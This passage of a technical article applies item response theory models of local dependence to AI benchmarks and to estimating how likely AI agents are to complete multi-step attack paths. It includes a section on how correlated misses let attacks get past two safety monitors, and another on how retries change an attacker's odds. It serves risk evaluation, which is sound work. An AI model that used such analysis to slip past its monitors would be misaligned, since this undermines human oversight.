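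The bifactor model's flexibility means it needs more data. For Luo's 30 items in six testlets, the testlet model has 66 parameters (30 discriminations, 30 difficulties and six variances), and the bifactor model has 90. The bifactor model also has trouble with small groups. For a version that lets group traits correlate, *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis* (2024) cites a necessary condition that every group contain at least two items. In the usual version, two items are not enough to determine both group slopes, because their extra association supplies roughly one number, the product of the slopes, and infinitely many pairs of slopes have the same product. Two items are enough for the testlet model because the general discriminations fix the ratio of the slopes.

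### Scoring a testlet as one item

An analyst can also treat a whole testlet as one item, which avoids modelling the dependence inside it. For example, five bugs in a codebase become a single item scored from 0 to 5. IRT models for items with several score levels, such as the generalised partial credit model, then estimate the probability of each score at each ability level. Local independence has to hold only between testlets, regardless of why the bugs within one are linked.

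The sum discards the pattern of results. An AI model that fixed the two easiest bugs gets the same score as one that fixed the two hardest, and the analyst can no longer estimate a separate difficulty and discrimination for each bug. Treating every pattern as its own category would keep this information, and DeMars mentions this option for short testlets. But five items have 32 possible patterns and ten have 1,024, so as testlets get longer, most patterns would have no data.

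Scoring a testlet by its total number of successes is useful for harm estimates because the top score means that every item succeeded. The probability of that score at a given θ is therefore the joint probability of success on all the items, including any dependence among them. An evaluator who builds a testlet from the five steps of a particular attack can read off the chance of completing all five without multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps. However, total scores don't show which steps succeeded. If a real attacker could skip step 3, the evaluator could not work out from the distribution of total scores how often the other four steps all succeed.

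### Models in which one result affects the next

Response dependence needs a different kind of model. Hoskens and De Boeck (1997) described a family of IRT models with added interactions between pairs of items. One of them shifts the difficulty of the later item after a success on the earlier one:

logit P₂ = a₂(θ − b₂) + δx₁

Here x₁ is 1 if step 1 succeeded and 0 if it failed, and δ (delta) is the size of the shift. A positive δ makes step 2 easier after a success, and a negative δ makes it harder. Marais and Andrich's version, described earlier, is the same model with b₂ measured from a different baseline.

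Wang and colleagues relate such models to earlier work, including a 1986 model by Robert Jannarone. They also mention Andrich and Kreiner (2010), who changed the Rasch model so that the probability of a response depends on the previous answer. The Rasch model is a simpler IRT model in which every item has the same discrimination.

In the password example from the first section, the AI model entered the server in 80% of attempts with the password and 20% without it. The logits are 1.39 and −1.39, so δ is about 2.8. In the version with the alarm, the rates were 30% and 70%, so δ is about −1.7. Setting x₁ = 1 gives the conditional probability of step 2 without averaging over an unobserved γ.

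These estimates come from repeated runs of a single AI model, whereas estimating σ² requires many AI models. With 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the first δ is about 1.8 to 3.8. This interval is wide, but more runs will narrow it, and an evaluator can get more runs much more easily than more unrelated AI models.

Direct effects can produce dependence that a testlet effect could match only with a very large variance. In the earlier example of response dependence, the chance of success on the later item was 73% after a success on the earlier item and 27% after a failure, so δ = 2. If AI models succeed on the earlier item half the time, the residual correlation is 0.46. With a = 1 and difficulty equal to ability, a testlet effect would need a σ² of almost 6 to produce the same correlation. AI models would then differ far more in their aptitude for this one testlet than in ability.

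A large δ doesn't prove that step 1 affects step 2. If the test server crashes in a third of runs, both steps fail in those runs, and in a model without a term for crashes, the estimate of δ will include the resulting association. Evaluators can distinguish an effect of step 1 from the effect of crashes by running the experiment described earlier, in which they supply a correct output for step 1.

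If step 1 is a strict prerequisite for step 2, the logit of step 2 after a failure at step 1 is minus infinity, and no finite δ fits. It is simpler to estimate the chance of step 2 only from runs in which step 1 succeeded.

Longer chains have more possible shifts. Ten steps form 45 pairs, and a benchmark will rarely have enough runs to estimate a δ for each. If only neighbouring steps can interact, only nine pairs remain. In an antedependence model, each observation in an ordered series depends on a limited number of those just before it. *Bayesian Modeling of Local Item Dependence in IRT Testlet Data* (2026) applies such models to testlets. The ordering suits an agent working through a task, but the assumption that each step depends only on the few before it can be poor for some attacks. For example, the agent may find a password at step 2 and not use it until step 9.

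### Copulas

A copula is a function that joins separate probabilities into a joint distribution while leaving each of them unchanged. In a copula IRT model, every item keeps its ordinary success curve, and one or more extra parameters describe how the item results depend on each other at a fixed θ. Robitzsch (2024), in *Pairwise Likelihood Estimation of the 2PL Model with Locally Dependent Item Responses*, uses a normal copula, in which the extra parameter ρ is a correlation between unobserved normal scores.

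If two items each have a one-half chance of success at some θ, a normal copula with ρ = 0.35 gives a 31% chance of success on both. That chance is 37% with ρ = 0.7 and 19% with ρ = −0.35. Each item's own chance stays at one half in all three cases. A testlet effect would flatten the items' curves as it linked them, so the a and b of a copula model are easier to use when predicting a single item. Copulas can also model negative dependence, but only to a limited extent in larger groups. For example, if every pair among five items has the same correlation, ρ cannot be below −0.25.

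The parameter ρ describes the association without explaining what causes it. A normal copula also captures only pairwise correlations. In the first section's example, where item 3 is correct exactly when items 1 and 2 agree, every pairwise correlation is zero, so a normal copula would treat the items as independent and give half the true probability that all three are correct.

Robitzsch also covers a method that takes less computation, for analysts who want good item parameters but don't need to measure the dependence. It fits the success curves to pairs of items, leaving out pairs within the same testlet. This keeps the dependent pairs from distorting the curves, but the method doesn't estimate how likely success is on both items in such a pair.

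### Which model suits which cause

| Likely cause of the dependence | Suitable model | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Some AI models know a shared codebase or document better than others | Testlet model | Only positive dependence; the same discrimination applies to θ and γ |
| An omitted skill or tool matters more for some items than for others | Bifactor model | Needs more items per group and more AI models |
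| A scaffold affects several codebases, each with its own peculiarities | Nested effects for scaffold and codebase | Needs constraints, and several codebases per scaffold |
| A step uses the output of an earlier one, or inherits its errors | Model with a shift δ | Needs ordered results; also absorbs shared causes such as crashes |
| Two items are near-paraphrases, or the cause is unknown | Copula or covariance model | Does not say what would happen if conditions changed |
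| Several causes at once, and only the total result matters | Testlet scored as one item | No predictions for other combinations of items |

Using a testlet or nested model also requires deciding whether each effect belongs to the AI model or to the run. If γ reflects what the AI model learned about a codebase in training, it will be the same in every run, and an attacker who fails once because of a low γ will probably keep failing. If γ reflects a corrupted file or a slow server, it changes from run to run, and a second attempt may go better. A benchmark with one run per item cannot distinguish these cases.

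*A Model Evaluation When Associations Exists Across Testlets* examines testlet effects that are related to each other. For example, an AI model that is unusually good with one company's simulated network may also be good with another's. The conventional assumption that the γs are independent would then make success on each network look like separate evidence of general ability. In that study, the Rasch subdimension model, which is built for related groups of items, did better than the Rasch version of the testlet model.

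### When the data cannot decide

Edward Ip's result, mentioned earlier, means that analysts cannot always identify the right row of the table from fit to the data. His paper, *Empirically indistinguishable multidimensional IRT and locally dependent unidimensional item response models*, appeared online in 2009 and in print in 2010.

An extra ability and local dependence can produce the same results. A bifactor model has an ability θ and a group trait η. Averaging over η at each value of θ gives a model in which θ is the only ability and the items of a group are locally dependent. Both models assign the same probability to every pattern of results, so no amount of data from the benchmark itself can favour one over the other.

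The interpretation of γ matters when an evaluator predicts performance on a new cluster of items. Suppose an AI model fixes all five bugs in a Rust codebase. Its θ is already known from other tasks, each bug has a = 1 and a difficulty equal to θ, and σ² = 1. The success rate suggests a positive γ, and the chance that the model would fix a sixth such bug in the same codebase is about 75%. The evaluator then wants to predict whether it would fix an equally difficult bug in another Rust codebase. If γ reflects skill with Rust, the chance is still about 75%. If γ reflects familiarity with the first codebase, the model's γ for the second is unknown and the chance is 50%. If the benchmark had only one Rust codebase, the evaluator can't tell from its results which interpretation is right.

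The same ambiguity affects estimates for a whole attack. Two steps may be correlated on a benchmark because they need the same skill, because they ran on the same simulated network, or because the second used a file that the first left behind. In an attack on a different network, the shared skill would still link the steps, a new γ would replace the effect of the simulated network, and the file would link them only if the attacker's first step also left one. An evaluator who applies a single correlation from the benchmark to the new attack assumes that all three sources of correlation carry over in the same way.

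Better benchmark design can separate some of these explanations. With several codebases in each language, an analyst can estimate one effect for the language and another for the codebase, much as Wang and colleagues separated days from articles. If evaluators test their model by hiding a few random items in each codebase and predicting those, they can use the other items to estimate γ, and the predictions will look good whichever explanation is correct. Hiding entire codebases is a harder test, and it is closer to the task of estimating how an AI model would perform against a target that no benchmark contains.

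## How dependence changes the probability that every step succeeds

The probability that two steps of a harm path both succeed is higher than the product of their marginal probabilities if their residual correlation is positive, and lower if it is negative. The calculations below hold ability fixed and take each step's marginal probability as known, so any gap between the product and the true probability comes from dependence alone.

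### Two steps

Let p₁ and p₂ be the marginal probabilities of the two steps, and score a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Multiplying the two results gives 1 only if both steps succeed, so the covariance of the results is P(both) − p₁p₂. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a result that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Therefore

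P(both) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where φ (phi) is the residual correlation. In the earlier password example, where both marginal probabilities were 0.5 and both steps succeeded in 40 attempts out of 100, φ is 0.6. In the version with the alarm it is −0.4.

The joint-to-product ratio is the true probability that all steps succeed, divided by the product of their marginal probabilities. For two steps with the same probability p, it is 1 + φ(1 − p)/p. A residual correlation of 0.1 has these effects:

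| Probability of each step | Product | True probability of both | Joint-to-product ratio | Chance of step 2 after success at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00109 | 10.9 | 0.109 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.019 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.819 | 1.01 | 0.91 |

The last column shows why the ratio varies so much. A step that usually succeeds 1% of the time succeeds 10.9% of the time after a success at step 1, whereas a step that usually succeeds 90% of the time can improve only a little. Even a weak correlation can therefore make the product of the marginal probabilities badly wrong when both steps are unlikely, though the product is fairly accurate when both are likely.

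Getting past a safeguard is also a step in a harm path. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses have a correlation of 0.3. An attack then gets past both 3.7% of the time, instead of the 1% expected if the misses were independent, and the second monitor misses 37% of the attacks that the first one missed. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the value of a second check depends on this conditional miss rate. They expect it to be well above the second check's overall miss rate when both checks read the same inputs.

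The marginal probabilities limit the range of φ. If one step has a success probability of 0.01 and the other 0.5, φ cannot exceed about 0.1, because the rarer step must fail in most cases where the likelier step succeeds. If both have a success probability of 0.01, φ cannot go below about −0.01, where the two steps never succeed together.

An evaluator therefore can't measure φ on benchmark items of medium difficulty and apply it to rare steps. Under the normal copula from the previous section, suppose two steps have unobserved scores with a correlation of 0.25. If each step succeeds half the time, φ is 0.16. If each succeeds 1% of the time, φ is only 0.034, and both succeed with probability 0.00044. That is still over four times the 0.0001 expected if the steps were independent, but using the φ of 0.16 would give 17 times that value.

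### Several steps that share an effect

The testlet model extends this to longer paths. All k steps share one effect, γ, and step i succeeds with probability pᵢ(γ), which increases with γ. As in the previous section, the true probability that every step succeeds is the average over γ of the product of the pᵢ(γ). This is always at least as large as the product of the marginal probabilities, which are the averages of each pᵢ(γ) over γ.

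To prove this for two steps, draw two values of γ independently and call them γ and γ′. Whichever value is larger gives both steps their higher probability, so the expression

(p₁(γ) − p₁(γ′)) × (p₂(γ) − p₂(γ′))

is never negative. Multiplying it out gives four terms. Two of them, p₁(γ)p₂(γ) and p₁(γ′)p₂(γ′), each have an average equal to the average of the product. The other two combine separate draws, so each has an average equal to the product of the averages, and both have a minus sign. Since the whole expression cannot have a negative average, the average of the product is at least the product of the averages.

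For a third step, we can treat p₁(γ)p₂(γ) as a single function. It rises with γ because both of its factors do, so the same argument applies to it and p₃(γ). We can repeat this for any number of steps.

If two steps are independent given γ and have the same success curve p(γ), the probability that both succeed exceeds the product of their average success rates by exactly the variance of p(γ). A large variance in γ therefore matters little when the steps are so easy that every plausible γ leaves their success rate near 1.

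Reliability engineers know this result in a more general form. In *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966) called random variables associated if any two nondecreasing functions of them have a covariance of at least zero. The results of steps that share one γ meet this condition. Huseby and Dahl prove, in the University of Oslo course *STK3405*, that for associated variables between 0 and 1, the mean of the product is at least the product of the means.

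The proof requires γ to help every step. In the browser and debugger example, the balance between the two tools helped web items and hurt debugging items. The expression above is then never positive, and a web step and a debugging step succeed together less often than the product of their success probabilities. With several steps of each kind, the direction of the difference depends on the mix.

Under response dependence, the probability that every step succeeds is at least the product of the marginal probabilities if each step is most likely to succeed after an unbroken run of successes. A step's marginal probability is an average over all possible histories, so it cannot exceed the probability after unbroken success. The exact rule for a harm path multiplies these higher or equal probabilities instead of the marginals. The alarm example doesn't meet the condition, because the server was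 easier to enter after a failure to get the password.

### An exact case

One case with normally distributed scores needs no calculus. Suppose step i succeeds when its score, Z + eᵢ, is above zero, where Z is an effect shared by all steps and eᵢ is noise specific to that step. Z and the noise terms are independent standard normal variables. Each step then succeeds half the time, and the scores of any two steps have a correlation of ½ because Z supplies half the variance of each.

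All k steps succeed when every eᵢ is above −Z. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, −Z has the same distribution as each eᵢ, so all the steps succeed when −Z is the smallest of k + 1 independent draws from the same distribution. Each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability is 1/(k + 1). For four steps this is 1/5, or 0.20, whereas the product of their marginal probabilities is 0.0625.

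*Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo, 2020) gives Steck's formula for any correlation ρ between scores. At a given Z, each step succeeds with probability Φ(Z√(ρ/(1 − ρ))), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The probability that all k steps succeed is the average over Z of this probability raised to the k-th power. When ρ = ½, the probability for each step reduces to Φ(Z), which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average of its k-th power is again 1/(k + 1). *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) gives separate formulas for the probability that two or three normal variables are all positive, and at a correlation of ½ these give the same values, 1/3 and 1/4.

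A score correlation of ½ is high. In the testlet model with a discrimination of 1, it requires a σ² of about 3.3, while the simulation studies that Luo reviewed used values only up to 2. The table therefore includes a correlation of 0.25, which is close to the value for σ² = 1.

| Steps, each with probability ½ | Independent | Score correlation 0.25 | Score correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
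| 3 | 0.125 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.027 | 0.091 |

For two steps, even the stronger correlation raises the probability by only a third. For ten steps, it raises the probability about 93-fold, and the weaker correlation raises it about 27-fold. An evaluator who finds that multiplying the steps' probabilities works well for pairs of steps can't assume it also works for a long path.

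With positively correlated steps, multiplying the marginal probabilities underestimates the chance that all succeed, by a larger factor when there are more steps or each is less likely to succeed. If each of four steps has a 10% chance of success and the score correlation is still ½, all four succeed about 0.9% of the time. Multiplying their marginal probabilities gives 0.01%, which is too low by a factor of about 90.

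The gap between the dependent and independent probabilities of completing the path grows with the number of steps, because each success is evidence that the shared effect is favourable. In the exact case, the first step succeeds with probability 1/2, the second with probability 2/3 if the first did, and the third with probability 3/4 if the first two did. If the steps were independent, each of these probabilities would be 1/2, and the probability of completing the path would halve with each added step.

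Pinasco and colleagues show that under a positive correlation ρ, the probability instead falls roughly as k^(1 − 1/ρ), where k is the number of steps, apart from factors that change much more slowly. When ρ = ½, doubling the number of steps in a long path roughly halves the chance of completing it. *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation* (2026), a paper on correlated loan defaults, finds the same power for any fixed marginal probability strictly between 0 and 1.

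These results for very long paths depend on a few runs in which Z is high enough to make every step almost certain to succeed. The model includes such runs because a normal distribution has no upper limit, but they may not occur with AI agents, which may make occasional mistakes even under the most favourable conditions. If each step has an additional, independent 1% chance of failing, the probability of completing k steps is multiplied by 0.99ᵏ. This lowers the estimate by about 10% for ten steps and by over 99% for 500 steps.

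### OR gates and retries

At an OR gate, where one success is enough, positive dependence instead lowers the probability of success. The gate fails only if every input fails, and a shared effect makes it more likely that they all fail together. In the exact case, four inputs all fail with probability 1/5, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.80. If the inputs were independent, that probability would be 0.9375. Huseby and Dahl derive this reverse inequality by applying the first one to failures instead of successes.

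Many harm models contain both kinds of gate, so ignoring a shared effect can make the estimate either too high or too low. Suppose an attacker has several routes to a target, each route has two steps, and every step has probability ½. With two routes, the probability that at least one works is 0.44 if all the steps are independent and 0.47 if they all share the effect Z. With four routes, the probabilities are 0.68 and 0.59. The shared effect makes each route more likely to work, but it also makes the extra routes less useful as backups, and with four routes this loss outweighs the gain.

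A retry works like another input to an OR gate. If a single attempt at a step succeeds half the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who has failed three times still has a 50% chance on the fourth attempt. If the attempts share Z, as in the exact case, that chance is only 20%, because an AI model that has failed three times is probably poorly suited to this target.

To account for retries, an evaluator needs to know what stays the same between attempts. For example, an attacker might make five complete attempts at the four-step attack from the exact case.

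| What the steps share | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 28% |
| An effect that stays the same across attempts | 20% | 41% |
| An effect that changes with each attempt | 20% | 67% |

The second row matches the earlier example of an AI model that learned about a codebase in training, and the third row matches the example of a slow server. A single attempt succeeds 20% of the time in both cases, but the attacker's chance of success over five attempts differs by 26 percentage points.

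### Bounds that need no assumption about dependence

An evaluator who knows nothing about the dependence between steps can still limit the probability that all of them succeed. George Boole described these limits in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet derived them explicitly in 1935. For n steps,

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all steps succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The upper limit holds because a path cannot succeed more often than its least likely step. The path reaches that limit if every other step succeeds whenever the least likely one does. The lower limit comes from adding up the steps' failure probabilities, because the path fails most often when no two steps fail in the same run.

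| Path | Lower limit | Product of marginals | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps at 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Four steps at 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.5 |
| Four steps at 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.656 | 0.9 |
| Ten steps at 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.904 | 0.99 |

When steps rarely succeed, the limits are far apart, and an evaluator learns mainly that the risk is no greater than the probability of the least likely step. When steps usually succeed, the limits are closer together, and the product of the step probabilities lies near the lower one. In the last row, unknown dependence could lower the probability of success below that product by at most 0.004 but raise it above by up to 0.086.

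An OR gate has matching limits. The probability of at least one success is no lower than the highest single probability and no higher than the sum of all the probabilities (or 1, if the sum exceeds 1). Four inputs with probability 0.5 therefore give a range from 0.5 to 1, which includes both the 0.80 and the 0.9375 calculated above.

Partial knowledge narrows these ranges. If an evaluator has good reason to think each step is most likely to succeed when all earlier steps have succeeded, the lower limit for the whole path rises to the product of the marginals. For four steps at 0.5, the range becomes 0.0625 to 0.5. Data on pairs of steps can lower the upper limit, since the whole path can't succeed more often than any two of its steps succeed together. In the exact case, each pair succeeds one third of the time, so the upper limit falls from 0.5 to 0.33. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling,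 Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a Sandia National Laboratories report, reviews ways to handle known and unknown dependence in risk assessments.

The limits are guaranteed to hold only if the marginal probabilities are correct. If an evaluator knows only that a step's probability lies between 0.05 and 0.2, they have to use 0.2 to calculate the upper limit for the path and 0.05 to calculate the lower limit.

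### Do correlated errors make long tasks fail faster?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that positively correlated errors make the success rate on a whole task fall faster with length than it would if errors were independent. They tested 10 open-weight language models as agents on 396 tasks of varying length, and some models did worse on longer tasks than their success on short tasks would suggest. They attribute this to agents' tendency to persist with a wrong hypothesis.

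An appendix to the paper offers a mathematical basis for this claim. Each of T steps fails with probability ε (epsilon), and the failures of any two steps have covariance ρε². This ρ is a scaling factor and not a correlation. When ε = 0.1, for example, ρ = 1 means a correlation of 0.11. Khanal and colleagues correctly show that a positive ρ increases the variance of the number of failed steps. They then conclude that

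P(all steps succeed) ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2)

which would mean that success becomes less likely as ρ rises.

Two steps are enough to show that this bound is wrong. Both steps fail with probability ε² + ρε². The probability that both succeed is 1, minus the two failure probabilities, plus the probability that both fail, since the subtraction counted that case twice:

P(both succeed) = 1 − 2ε + ε² + ρε² = (1 − ε)² + ρε²

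The first term, (1 − ε)², is the probability under independence, so a positive ρ raises the chance of success. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1, both steps succeed with probability 0.82, compared with 0.81 under independence. The paper's formula gives an upper limit of about 0.811, which is below the true value. With ρ = 9, the largest value possible for this ε, the two steps always succeed or fail together. The true probability is then 0.90, but the formula gives an upper limit of 0.75.

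When two steps each fail with a fixed probability ε, positive correlation between them raises both the variance of the failure count and the probability of no failures. It is therefore an error to infer from the higher variance that fewer runs will succeed. With ε = 0.1, one expects 20 failed steps in 100 runs, whatever the correlation. If the steps are independent, about 81 runs have no failure, 18 have one and 1 has two. If their correlation ρ is 1/9, about 82 runs have no failure, 16 have one and 2 have two. The failures are concentrated in fewer runs, which leaves more runs without any.

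With three or more steps, positive correlation between every pair no longer guarantees that all the steps succeed more often than they would under independence. Suppose three steps each fail 10% of the time, and their failures come either singly or all three at once. If all three fail together in 1.2% of runs, every pair of failures is positively correlated, but all three steps succeed in only 72.4% of runs, compared with 72.9% under independence. This pattern is contrived and doesn't match the paper's explanation. If an agent that has made a mistake is more likely to make another, then each step is most likely to succeed when every earlier step has succeeded. As shown earlier, the probability that the whole task succeeds is then at least the product of the steps' individual success rates.

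In their discussion, Khanal and colleagues say that the probability of failing the whole task grows at least in proportion to ε × exp(ρT). That growth can't continue indefinitely, because a probability can't exceed 1. Fréchet's lower limit on the probability of success also means that the probability of failure is at most εT, which grows only in proportion to the task's length, T.

They therefore recommend that developers prioritise reducing the correlation between errors over reducing ε alone. But in the two-step example, removing the positive correlation while keeping each step's failure rate fixed would slightly lower the success rate, from 0.82 to 0.81. Training an agent to recognise and correct its mistakes might both weaken the correlation and make later steps fail less often, but the benefit would then come from the lower failure rates.

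Qwen3 30B, one of the tested models, completed 76% of short tasks and 22% of long ones. Khanal and colleagues treat a long task as roughly four short ones and compare the 22% with 0.758⁴, which is 33%. The shortfall may occur because the steps of a long task are harder. If the four parts were independent and each succeeded about 69% of the time instead of 76%, the model would complete 22% of long tasks without any correlation between errors.

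Wang, Wen and colleagues analyse such results more usefully by defining λₜ (lambda) as the chance that a run fails at step t, given that it has not failed before. They multiply the values of 1 − λₜ to obtain the chance of reaching the end, which is the exact rule for a harm path written in terms of failures. Runs of a long task can succeed less often than one would predict from the failure rate of the first steps only if λₜ rises later. It could rise because later steps are harder, a long context makes the language model less accurate, or the agent runs out of tokens. Negative dependence can also raise it, as when an early success trips an alarm.

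Errors that cause further errors don't lower the success rate of a task that requires every step to be right, because the first error already means failure. Persistent errors do more damage in tasks where an agent could recover from a mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run can be clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. In each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of irreversible failure. If agents never recover, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance of recovering in each step, about 60% do. The chance of completing all 100 steps without any error is about 5% in both cases.

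Evaluators can look for these causes by recording, at each step, the proportion of runs that fail among those that have succeeded so far. A shared effect tends to lower this rate over successive steps, because runs with an unfavourable γ fail early and drop out. In the exact case, the rate falls from 1/2 at the first step to 1/3 at the second and 1/4 at the third. A rising rate therefore means that something is making runs more likely to fail at later steps, by enough to outweigh this selection. A flat rate is harder to interpret, because an increase in step difficulty can cancel out the effect of weaker runs dropping out.

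## Evidence from simulations and human examinations

Psychometricians have studied local dependence in real examinations and in simulations, where they know the amount of dependence. Ignoring this dependence usually has little effect on how test takers rank, but it makes their estimated abilities look more precise than they are.

### Yen's Q3

In 1984, Wendy Yen introduced Q3, the most widely used measure of local dependence. To compute it, the analyst fits an IRT model, estimates each test taker's ability, and calculates the probability of success on each item at that ability. The residual is the actual result (1 or 0) minus this probability. Q3 for two items is the correlation between their residuals across test takers.

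For example, suppose five AI models attempt two items, both with a discrimination of 1. Item 1 has a difficulty of 0 and item 2 has a difficulty of 1.

| AI model | Estimated ability | Item 1 probability | Item 1 result | Item 1 residual | Item 2 probability | Item 2 result | Item 2 residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.27 |
| B | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
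| C | 1 | 0.73 | 0 | −0.73 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| D | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.73 |
| E | −1 | 0.27 | 0 | −0.27 | 0.12 | 0 | −0.12 |

The correlation between the two sets of residuals is 0.64. Most of it comes from model C, which did worse than expected on both items, and model D, which did better than expected on both. Five models are far too few to show that the items really depend on each other.

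Even when items are locally independent, Q3 averages slightly below zero, because the analyst estimates ability from the same items. In the Rasch model, the most likely ability is the one at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number, so each test taker's residuals add up to zero. A positive residual on one item therefore requires negative residuals on other items.

The size of this effect follows from the variance of the residuals' sum, which is zero if the n residuals always add up to zero. That variance equals the sum of the residuals' n variances and n(n − 1) covariances. If all the variances are equal and all the covariances are equal, each covariance must be −1/(n − 1) times the variance, so the average Q3 is −0.11 for ten items and −0.02 for 50. According to Winsteps' *Table 23.99 Largest residual correlations for items*, Yen suggested adding 1/(n − 1) to Q3 to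 correct for this.

Particular items can be strongly dependent even when the average Q3 is close to its expected value. *Development and Psychometric Assessment of a Measurement Instrument for Functioning* (2026) describes a 55-item questionnaire for women with breast cancer. The questionnaire's average Q3 was −0.016, close to the expected −0.019, but the adjusted Q3 between the items on numbness at rest and numbness during activity was 0.70.

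### How high is too high?

*Critical Values for Yen's Q3* (Christensen, Makransky and Horton, 2017) reports that analysts have used Q3 cut-offs ranging from 0.1 to 0.7, often without justification. To find out how high Q3 gets by chance, Christensen and colleagues simulated tests with no local dependence, using 10, 15 or 20 items and between 200 and 1,000 test takers. They generated 10,000 data sets for each of 204 combinations of conditions and recorded the largest Q3 in each data set.

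The largest Q3 tended to be higher in tests with more items and lower in tests with more test takers, so no single cut-off suited every test. Subtracting the average Q3 from the largest gave more stable results. In the simulated conditions, a Q3 more than 0.2 above the average appeared to indicate dependence, and independent items were unlikely to produce a Q3 more than 0.3 above the average.

A more precise method is to simulate many data sets without local dependence from the IRT model fitted to one's own test and see how large Q3 gets. Christensen and colleagues did this for nine items on which teachers had rated the hyperactivity and impulsivity of 566 Danish schoolchildren. The highest Q3 in the real data was 0.34, between "blurts out answers" and "difficulty awaiting turn". The highest Q3 exceeded 0.24 in only 1% of the simulated data sets, so the 0.34 was unlikely to be due to chance.

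The cut-off also depends on whether the analyst chose the pair in advance. Nine items form 36 pairs, and the highest of 36 values will often be fairly large by chance. Christensen and colleagues found that Q3 for a single pair exceeded about 0.06 in 5% of simulations, while the highest Q3 among all 36 pairs exceeded 0.19 in 5%. An evaluator who suspects that two benchmark items are locally dependent should therefore name them before calculating any correlations.

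Some researchers still use a fixed cut-off. *Cross-cultural adaptation and validation of a Moroccan Arabic version* (2026), which tests a ten-item nicotine dependence questionnaire, accepts a pair of items with a Q3 of 0.196 because it is below 0.20. With ten items, the average Q3 was probably near −0.11, which would put this pair about 0.31 above the average.

A fixed cut-off of 0.2 can also miss dependence that matters for estimates of harm. When a = 1, a testlet effect with σ² = 1 produces a correlation between results of at most about 0.17. Yet dependence of about this strength made the ten-step path in the previous section roughly 27 times as likely to succeed as it would be if the steps were independent. Analysts who know which items share a testlet can average Q3 over all pairs of items in it, which makes a weak effect easier to distinguish from noise.

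### Other tests for dependence

Chen and Thissen proposed two statistics, X² and G², that compare how many test takers should succeed on both items, on only one, or on neither with how many do. Suppose 200 AI models attempt two items. The fitted IRT model predicts that 80 will succeed on both, 30 on only the first, 30 on only the second, and 60 on neither. The actual numbers are 92, 18, 18 and 72. X² adds up the squared differences, each divided by the predicted number:

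144/80 + 144/30 + 144/30 + 144/60 = 13.8

If the items were independent, X² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so a value of 13.8 is strong evidence of dependence. G², which uses logarithms of the ratios between actual and predicted counts, is 15.2 here.

In Chen and Thissen's simulations with independent items, these statistics followed their expected distribution more closely than Q3 did. They were as good as Q3 at detecting surface dependence, such as that between paraphrases, but somewhat worse at detecting dependence from an omitted trait.

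An analyst can also test whether adding dependence to the IRT model improves its fit. According to Sideridis (2011), in *The Effects of Local Item Dependence on Estimates of Ability*, Francis Tuerlinckx and Paul De Boeck reported in 2001 that such a test has little power in the Rasch model and detects only extreme dependence or large numbers of dependent items. Tests of fit can also indicate dependence where none exists. When DeMars simulated 50 independent items, the testlet model always fitted significantly better than the correct model, although the improvement was tiny.

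### The consequences of ignoring testlets

DeMars also simulated tests that did contain testlets, then analysed them as if all the items were independent. Each test had 25 or 50 items in testlets of five, and each data set contained 2,000 simulated test takers. The testlet effects ranged from zero to slightly larger than the effect of ability. For an item of average discrimination, the largest was equivalent to a σ² of 1.44.

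One outcome was reliability, the squared correlation between estimated and true ability. A reliability of 1 means the estimates are perfect apart from their scale. Analysts of real tests have to estimate reliability because they don't know anyone's true ability, but DeMars knew it for every simulated test taker and could check the estimates.

| Result when the analysis ignores testlets | 25 items | 50 items |
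|---|---|---|
| True reliability | 0.775 | 0.864 |
| Estimated reliability | 0.827 | 0.901 |
| Average error in discrimination, strongest testlet effects | −0.19 | −0.31 |
| Typical error in difficulty, strongest testlet effects | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Typical error in difficulty with a bifactor model instead | 0.14 | 0.14 |

These results come from data that DeMars generated with a bifactor model. The reliabilities imply that the reported standard error of ability was about 0.42 in the shorter test, when the true figure was about 0.47, and about 0.31 in the longer test, when the true figure was about 0.37. Doubling the number of items made the ability estimates more precise, but the reported standard error went from 12% too small to 15% too small.

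The discriminations averaged 1.0, so ignoring the strongest testlet effects made the estimates about 19% too low in the shorter test and 31% too low in the longer one. This is the flattening from averaging over γ described earlier, which would lower the discrimination by about 36% for these testlets if the averaging were complete. Each testlet supplied a fifth of the items in the shorter test and a tenth in the longer one. The drop was smaller in the shorter test, probably because this larger share meant that the ability estimate partly included each testlet's γ.

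The flattening made easy items look harder and hard items look easier, so the errors in difficulty roughly cancelled in the average. Estimates for individual items could still be far from their true values.

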